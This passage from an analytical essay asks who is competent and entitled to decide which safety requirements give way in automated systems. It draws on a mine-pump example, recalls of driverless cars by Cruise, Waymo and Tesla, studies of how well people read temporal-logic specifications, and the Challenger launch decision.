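A harder problem is that the harm a revision does depends on facts about people. Suppose running the pump in methane has a 2 per cent chance of causing an explosion that kills everyone underground. If the pump stays off, the mine floods. Anyone trapped below the waterline drowns, and each miner with a clear exit has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to get out. These figures are illustrative.

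| People underground when both signals appear | Expected deaths if the pump runs | Expected deaths if it stays off |
|---|---|---|
| 30 miners with clear exits | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 3 trapped miners, everyone else out | 0.06 | 3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same formulas, and so the same distances between them, but which repair is safer changes from row to row. A fixed weight for each guarantee would be wrong in at least one of the first two rows. To find the right weights, engineers need a *hazard analysis*, a study of how a system could hurt people, how badly and how often.

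How often both signals appear together determines whether either repair is acceptable, but it doesn't change how far each repair is from the original specification. With 30 miners and clear exits, keeping the pump off is the better choice. If both signals appear together once a century, this repair leads to one expected death in about 3,300 years. If they appear together every week, it leads to about 1.6 expected deaths a year, and the owners should ventilate the mine or close it.

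The closest repair may also leave out a precaution that people need. Suppose the engineers exempt methane from the high-water guarantee and add a guarantee that an evacuation alarm sounds after both signals, so that the miners get out before the flood. The added guarantee makes the specification longer, which lowers its syntactic similarity to the original from 0.73 to 0.64 by AuRUS's formula.

If two repairs rest on the same assumptions and one gives up everything the other does and more, engineers can therefore use logical closeness to reject the one that gives up more, provided that the original guarantees were worth keeping. When each repair gives up something the other keeps, engineers need to know how severe each outcome is, how often people are exposed to it, and who those people are.

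Even a total of expected deaths leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. In the empty mine, running the pump might save the owners' equipment from the flood. If two mechanics have to go underground to keep it running, the same 2 per cent chance of an explosion means 0.04 expected deaths, with the mechanics bearing the risk for the owners' benefit.

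## What happened when vehicles stopped and when they relaxed a rule

The pump example compared two repairs using death rates invented for illustration. There is some real evidence for driverless cars, because they have stopped and broken rules on public roads. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach a safer place to stop, and in 2025 Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut. Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs until 2022, and Waymo's drove past stopped school buses.

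Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stop deliberately, whereas Waymo's cars passed the buses because of a software fault, so only the Tesla case tests whether it was wise to relax the rule.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It next tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

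The rule behind this manoeuvre was sensible. After a collision, Cruise's software looked for a minimal risk condition, the stable stop described earlier. This often meant leaving the traffic lane, since another driver might run into a car that stayed there, but after some kinds of collision the car was supposed to stay where it was. Cruise explained in its recall report that November that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over.

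Pulling over is safe only if nobody is underneath the car or in front of it, and in this case someone was. Pulling over may have been a sound fallback after a minor side impact, but the software selected it in a situation it was not designed for.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so the cars would stay still after a similar crash. By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

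A simpler rule, to stop and wait for help, would have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian. Cruise's designers had also wanted the car to keep the lane clear when it stopped, and it did the additional harm while moving to clear the lane. The simpler rule carries its own risk, because some cars will now stay in a lane where other drivers could hit them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and videos showed driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

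Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), in uncertain cases a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a remote worker before it crosses. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited a long time for a response and added to the congestion.

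A car that has asked for confirmation follows the rule

G((asked ∧ ¬answered) → X ¬cross).

The car can make progress only if someone eventually answers. That liveness assumption may well have held for every car in the city, but an unwritten assumption about response time failed.

A small shortage of remote workers is enough to cause this. Suppose they can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes. This happens even though the company has four times the capacity it normally needs, and a test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

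Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans.

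Waymo therefore relaxed one of its own precautions in response to the harm its stopped cars had caused. The change was deliberate, but the company announced it within days of the power cut, too early to have results. Waymo also reported how many dark signals its cars had crossed but not how many they had stalled at, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the precaution caused an obstruction.

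In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, one of the engineers who found the gap in the RSS formula, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could be worse than the outage because it might cut the connection to the remote workers altogether, and a car waiting for an answer would then never get one.

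### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to a limited group of drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving Beta software, which the person at the wheel has to supervise. The function let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions:

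1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla had deliberately relaxed the rule from "always stop" to "stop unless all seven conditions hold", much as the amended high-water guarantee requires the pump to run unless there is methane.

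There is a reasonable case for rolling stops. A car travelling at 5.6 miles per hour that responds within one second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about three metres, and a full stop at an empty junction protects nobody. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted there had been "no safety issues".

The fourth and fifth conditions were weak because they depended on what the car detected. If it failed to detect a cyclist, it met the fifth condition and rolled on, so the exemption could apply by mistake when stopping mattered most. A full stop would have given the sensors and the driver a second chance to detect the cyclist, and the cyclist more time to see the car.

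Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, which had been in use for 15 months. The recall covered 53,822 cars, but far fewer had the function at the start. The filing doesn't give the number of times they rolled through a junction, so the absence of known collisions doesn't provide a useful crash rate. Tesla also accepted in the filing that entering a junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of a collision.

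Tesla met NHTSA about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it. The filing's chronology lists no earlier meetings, and these came almost 15 months after the release, so Tesla had not sought an exemption in advance. Tesla had relaxed the rule deliberately and withdrew the relaxation under the regulator's scrutiny, but the recall does not establish how dangerous the relaxation was.

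The problem continued after the setting was removed. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same driving software, and Fortune (2023) reported that the recall notice again listed failing to stop completely as an example of unsafe behaviour.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin case the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

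Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were supposed to stay stopped for a bus with its stop signals on. They also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which included buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars then classified themselves as impeding the bus they had stopped for, and drove past to get out of its way.

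Waymo fixed the problem by stopping the software from ranking the rule against impeding other vehicles above the duty to stay stopped for the bus. In rulebook terms, the two rules had been in the wrong order for this situation. Waymo found that the order had not caused this behaviour before the new predictions were introduced. Developers therefore need to retest a ranking whenever they change the software that supplies its inputs, even if the ranking itself has not changed.

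This was a defect, because Waymo had chosen both rules but had not decided that a car should pass a bus while children were getting on or off. The case doesn't show whether a well-judged exception would be safe. It does show a danger in any system that lets one rule override another, which is that the override can be based on a false belief.

#### The recall and the investigations

Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September 2025. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

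Meanwhile, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children usually travel to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Complying would have narrowed the cars' operational design domain by a few hours each school day. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused. He suggests that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from buses.

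Waymo's chief safety officer defended the company's overall record, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Even if this is right, it is an average over all the cars' driving, so a car can be much safer than a human driver on most streets and still behave badly beside a school bus.

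The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published that March, before the board had determined the probable cause.

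Six vehicles passed that bus. The Waymo car was the only one without a driver and the first to stop. If it had stayed where it first stopped until the stop arms folded, it would have obeyed the law with a short delay. A confirmation check can fail because the remote worker answers too slowly, as in the San Francisco power cut, or answers wrongly, as happened here.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished its update. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, adds that NHTSA closed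 its first investigation and replaced it with the query, and that the total number of incidents is hidden.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The fault was active for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. That would be an improvement, though three a month would still be too many. Some of the later incidents, like the one in January, may also have had a different cause from the fault that led to Waymo's recall.

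### California's new enforcement rules

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the car's behaviour as dangerous.

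The section on notices sets no fine. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department investigates and decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if the company cannot do so. A restriction can limit the number of cars, the hours they run or where they may go.

These rules give companies a strong reason to obey traffic laws literally. A human driver who crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room risks one ticket, but a company that programs every car to do the same risks a notice wherever an officer sees it, and eventually its statewide permit. The officer must record the alleged violation, time, place, number plate and whether the automation was on, but does not have to record why the car crossed the line.

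A car that waits behind an obstacle leaves less of a record. Companies must report *immobilisations* every quarter, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* ties the term to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away, so a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then leaves by itself may not appear in the figures. If a company is unsure whether the department will accept its reason for crossing the line, its safest commercial choice is to make the car wait.

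Three things weaken this incentive. The department can ask for video and sensor data, which gives the company a chance to explain. Stopping in a junction can also break a traffic law, so an officer could issue a notice for that. California's deployment rules have long required manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. This exception covers the car that moves aside for the cyclist, but it would be hard to apply to a car that crosses the line only to save its passenger ten minutes.

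Most people probably want literal compliance at stop signs and around school buses, and the incentive does little harm there. The incentive is more worrying on a blocked street, where following the rule literally may keep a car in the path of an ambulance.

California has dealt with part of that problem separately. Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This lets officials narrow the operational design domain when the company may not know that conditions have changed.

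The deadline applies to the company's instruction, which it can send regardless of traffic. A requirement that every car leave within two minutes would be unrealisable, because a fire engine could block the only way out. The department's announcement requires cars already inside the area to leave but gives them no deadline, and any penalty depends on the circumstances. A car whose only exit is across a pavement still has to break either the requirement to leave or the rule against driving on the pavement.

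Companies must also respond to emergency officials within 30 seconds and be able to move a car as the officials direct. This rule would have helped a fire crew stuck behind a stalled car in the power cut, but it would not have cleared the backlog, because the 30-second limit does not cover requests from the cars.

### The missing counts

The four cases led their companies to make changes that point in different directions.

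| Case | Deliberate or a fault? | Known harm | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | a deliberate fallback, chosen by mistake | a pedestrian seriously injured | stay still after this kind of collision |
| Waymo in the power cut, 2025 | a deliberate precaution that took too long | blocked streets | cross dark junctions more readily |
| Tesla's rolling stop, 2020–22 | a deliberate relaxation | none known to Tesla | always make a full stop |
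| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | a fault | no collisions by the time of the recall | stay still for the bus |

Only Tesla's case directly tests a deliberate decision to relax a traffic law, and it has no known injuries and no published crash rate. The worst injury in these cases happened during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The cases don't show that stopping is more dangerous than breaking rules, because they became public when something had gone wrong or a regulator had objected. Nobody publishes a report when a car waits harmlessly behind a delivery van or prevents a crash by crossing a solid line.

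Recall reports have the same bias. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. A car that slowed for a shallow puddle and rightly continued would not appear in any recall. Similarly, if the mine's owners recorded only floods and explosions, they would never learn how often both signals came on and nothing happened.

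Companies also write many of these reports themselves. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted that it had filed a false report.

California's new figures will help a little. Companies must report both mileage and immobilisations, so the department can calculate the number of immobilisations per million miles. It can do the same for notices, although these include only violations that an officer saw. Neither figure would distinguish a deliberate breach from a fault, or show whether a breach prevented something worse.

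A fair comparison needs a record of every occasion when a car found no plan that satisfied all its rules, including those when nothing happened afterwards. The record should give the rules in conflict, the plan the car chose, the plans it rejected, the length of any stop, the people delayed and any near miss. Planners that use violation scores already calculate much of this, so companies could save it at little extra cost.

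Researchers would then have to compare crossing and waiting under similar conditions. If cars cross the line only when the road is empty and wait when it is busy, crossing will look safer than it is. Researchers could match cases by traffic, speed and visibility, or replay each conflict in simulation with the car making the other choice.

Researchers would also need a very large number of cases. Suppose that waiting leads to a crash once in 10,000 conflicts and going round does so twice in 10,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 235,000 conflicts handled each way. Near misses and hard braking are more common than crashes, so researchers could get an answer sooner by counting those instead, provided that they predict injuries.

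## Who is able and entitled to choose what gives way

Better records would help people predict what a revised rule will do, but would not settle who may revise it. Whoever revises it needs two things that a person can easily have separately: *competence*, the ability to foresee a revision's consequences, and *standing*, the right to impose those consequences on the people at risk.

Suppose the three miners trapped below the waterline can telephone the surface. On the earlier figures, they will drown if the pump stays off, and running it in methane has a 2 per cent chance of killing them. An engineer can tell them the odds, but if nobody else is underground, the choice is theirs. Now suppose 30 colleagues are still on their way out. Running the pump would still minimise expected deaths (0.66 rather than 3.03), but it would raise each colleague's risk of dying from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The trapped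 miners have no right to accept that risk for the other 30, and calculating the odds does not give the engineer that right either.

Road users cannot decide by agreement which requirements give way, because no vehicle could operate if every pedestrian had a veto. A public authority therefore has to accept or refuse risks on their behalf. The people at risk are often not customers. In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), most respondents seemed to have encountered automated vehicles while sharing the road with them, and only a few as passengers. Some complained about vehicles that broke traffic laws and others about vehicles that blocked the road, so one change to the rules would not satisfy everybody.

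| Who might choose | What they can foresee | Their claim to impose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | how the system responds to its inputs, but less about the place where it will work | weak, because their employer gains from a weaker requirement |
| Operators | present conditions, such as who is underground | weak, for the same reason |
| Regulators | what the evidence they obtain shows | strong, if the law gives them authority and they hear the people at risk |
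| People at risk | how a risk would affect their own lives | strong for their own risk, weak for other people's |
| The machine | the latest sensor readings, if it interprets them correctly | none, because nobody can hold it to account |

### Can people tell what a specification permits?

An engineer who approves a weaker guarantee has to judge everything it permits. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could do this. Each participant saw 30 simple game boards on which a blue team had to capture a flag and avoid stationary red opponents. Each board came with a specification of the blue team's movements in signal temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

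Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Most of the mistakes were dangerous. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer who did this with the pump might picture a normal day, see the pump drain the mine, and approve a specification that also lets it run when methane is present.

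Participants familiar with formal methods scored only modestly better, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly help, although participants preferred it. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier papers that called such specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

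The participants were new to the game and could lose only a few dollars, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real robots. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than a vehicle would need.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), asked 55 participants to judge whether specifications were valid. Some had to draw three winning routes before they could call a specification valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. Part of this group also had software that rejected any route outside the specification. A control group answered without having to draw routes.

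| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people analysed in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an improvement of less than 15 percentage points.

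The routes people drew help to explain their errors. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had understood the formula well enough to find three winning routes, but it could still allow a losing one. One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is how a synthesis tool treats the environment. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases and show them to the person checking.

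Even trained people misread temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) catalogued misconceptions among students and researchers who knew LTL. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) adds five sets of survey data collected over three years. One common error is to drop or add a G by accident. Without its G, the pump's methane guarantee would apply only to the first step of operation.

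*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) provides some evidence that people with no training in logic can work with logical queries. Participants described behaviour they wanted to see from a software agent, and an interface turned their descriptions into queries. They wrote and read these queries with significant success. But approving a repair is harder than finding an example of a behaviour, because it requires judging every behaviour that a formula allows.

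Halder and colleagues mention such doubts about interpretability and reply that in engineering practice experts write the specifications, or software derives them from data. Either way, someone still has to check that a formula means what the people at risk need. Software can do part of the checking. It could have solved every one of these game boards, because "winning" was exactly defined. People have to do the checking where nobody has written the intention down, as with the trapped miners.

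Users may do better if they judge behaviours instead of formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method where the user only labels example behaviours as acceptable or not, and can answer questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each label removed half the candidates, nine labels would be enough to choose among the 481 repairs that AuRUS found for the pump. A single example, with both signals on and the pump running, distinguishes the two exemptions. However, the method relies on the user knowing the right answer, and one mistaken label can eliminate the right formula.

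### What a crowd of drivers preferred

Members of the public can judge examples too. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same traffic scenario in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The participants made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. The researchers compared the crowd's overall preferences with a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data.

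The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked. On the rest, it matched the crowd's choice 78.9 per cent of the time. It did fairly well, since the median participant matched the crowd 84.1 per cent of the time. No ranking could match everyone, though. Participants split more evenly than 60 to 40 in about 11 per cent of pairs, and more than nine out of ten agreed in 45 per cent.

One of the disagreements concerned a trivial improvement on a high-priority rule. In one video the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people who saw the pair preferred the second video, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because driving on the correct side had priority over clearance.

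A model that matches the crowd's preferences better on average can still make an error that no regulator should accept. Helou and colleagues also trained statistical models on the preferences, and the most accurate, a random forest, agreed with the crowd 82.3 per cent of the time. But when the car had to hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, this model selected hitting the pedestrian, whereas the rulebook and 29 of the 34 people who saw this pair of options selected hitting the vehicle.

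Later work found a similar level of agreement. *ScenicRules* (2026) tested a different rulebook on the same data and found that it differed from the crowd's choices in about 20 per cent of comparisons. Rulebooks adjusted to particular scenarios matched those choices better than a single general rulebook. In one scenario, the general rulebook gave priority to swerving to gain clearance, whereas the adjusted one gave more weight to behaviour that other road users could easily understand. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared a scripted safety ranking with the choices of 21 people in seven scenarios, but the survey was not intended to be representative of the public.

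Helou and colleagues accepted only participants who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. This is a sensible test of competence, but it excludes many of the people whom a car may hit, including children. In one pair, all 14 participants thought the car was too cautious when it changed lanes to leave more room for pedestrians beside the road. Pedestrians might have disagreed. The study is good evidence of what experienced drivers find reasonable, but drivers cannot accept a risk on behalf of people on the pavement.

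### The developer as judge in its own cause

Developers sometimes offer to settle these questions for everyone. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* describes foundational driving rules "defined by our team" and suggests they could guide public officials. Aptiv has expertise, since it bought nuTonomy, where Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks, but it also has a commercial interest in rules its own cars can follow.

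The Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster is a well-known case of an organisation relaxing its own safety requirement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings. NASA first found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested how much damage a ring could survive and decided the margin was adequate, so the flights continued. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised this reasoning. When a ring eroded a third of the way to the point of failure, NASA called this a safety factor of three, although erosion of any depth meant the joint was not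 working as designed. In 1985, after gas had burned through one ring and damaged its backup, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching. A manager then waived the constraint for one flight after another.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgement. The next flight returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan argues that managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly break the rules, but that pressure to keep the launch schedule had shaped what seemed reasonable to everyone.

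A series of automated repairs could drift in the same way. If a tool measures each repair against the current specification, every step may be small even when the total change is large. Engineers therefore also need to compare each repair with the original requirement.

The main criticism of Vaughan is that she attributes to culture what was really an exercise of power. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers evidently did not regard the risk as normal, since they advised against flying with the rings colder than 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

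Normalisation explains well how a known fault lasted for more than four years, but power better explains the final decision. The two accounts call for different remedies. An outside reviewer who starts from the original requirement can detect drift, but engineers whose managers may overrule them need someone outside the company who can stop the launch.

The decision also failed on competence, because the people who knew the joint best had the figures they needed but did not put them together. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and among those flights damage showed no clear relation to temperature. The commission later included the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the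 seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The crew, who bore the risk, took no part in the decision.

Voluntary commitments raise a similar problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, so it does little good if the company can withdraw it then. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *Time* he was concerned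 that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The pledge was not a formal specification, so nobody could have tested whether it was realisable. Anthropic may be right about its competitors, but it was deciding whether to keep a promise that restricted its own business.

### When software infers the priorities

If developers have too little standing to choose what gives way and the public has too little technical knowledge, software might connect the two groups. Georgescu and colleagues hope that software will derive priorities from stakeholders' principles. They name the client, the manufacturer and the country's laws as possible sources of those principles, which would give the miners a say only through the law.

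A full ranking takes a great deal of work. Helou and colleagues point out that a rulebook with *n* rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Their 14 rules have 91 pairs, and the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues thought a city might need have 19,900, too many for a public meeting to discuss.

Suppose the mine's owners state that protecting life comes before protecting equipment. The software infers that the methane guarantee outranks the high-water guarantee, because an explosion usually kills more people than a flood. This works until a rockfall traps the three miners. If they drown, the owners can say that they put life first, and the developer can say that the software applied the owners' principle. A proof would not help decide who was responsible, because it could show only that the pump followed the ranking, and whether the ranking followed from the principle is a matter of interpretation.

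Someone therefore has to be accountable for the ranking itself. Before the pump goes into service, that person should see how it would act under the inferred ranking in difficult cases, including the one with the trapped miners, and then accept, correct or reject the ranking. The software would still save most of the work, since it could pick out the cases in which two plausible readings of a principle lead to different actions.

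### Dividing the decision

These arguments favour dividing the decision according to who is competent and who has standing:

1. A public authority hears the people at risk and sets limits on how severe and how likely the harm may be.
2. A tool proposes repairs and shows the worst behaviour that each would newly permit.
3. A named person chooses a repair within the limits and signs for it, with reasons, evidence and a review date.
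4. While the system runs, it may switch only between specifications that someone has already approved in this way.

The authority could set limits without ranking every guarantee. For the mine, it could set a maximum yearly risk of death for each miner and require an evacuation alarm. The crowd study suggests that this is realistic, because people agreed strongly on many cases even though no single ranking fitted them all. The person who signs would need a hazard analysis to show which repairs stay within the authority's limits.

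A signature alone is weak protection. A Thiokol manager signed the recommendation to launch *Challenger*. The signer should therefore not report to anyone responsible for the production schedule, and should see the original requirement alongside the latest version. People tend to approve what they are shown, so it would also help to ask the signer to choose between several repairs instead of asking whether one is acceptable. Siu and colleagues recommend this for validation in general.

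Restricting changes during operation also suits current technology. Georgescu and colleagues' search is too slow to respond to a conflict as it happens, so they suggest predicting failures and preparing adapted specifications in advance. People would then have time to examine each one.

The most serious objection is that an approved set covers only the conflicts that somebody foresaw, but systems need to adapt mainly because people fail to foresee things. Suppose the only approved response to both signals is to stop the pump and sound the alarm. When the rockfall traps the three miners, they drown even though everyone followed the rules. A system free to revise its own priorities might have saved them.

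The mine could reduce this danger by letting the shift manager depart from the approved set in an emergency and explain the decision afterwards. US aviation rules give pilots a similar power, and the regulator can demand a written report. This works when a person on site has a few minutes to think. Nobody can authorise a departure when a driverless car has two seconds to act, so restricting the car to approved responses will sometimes cause an injury that a less restricted one would have avoided.

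The restriction does, however, prevent the car from making an exception because of a mistaken belief, like the one that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. It is worth accepting if mistaken exceptions would hurt more people than rigid responses do. They probably would while cars still misjudge ordinary situations such as a stopped bus, but nobody has yet counted either kind of injury.
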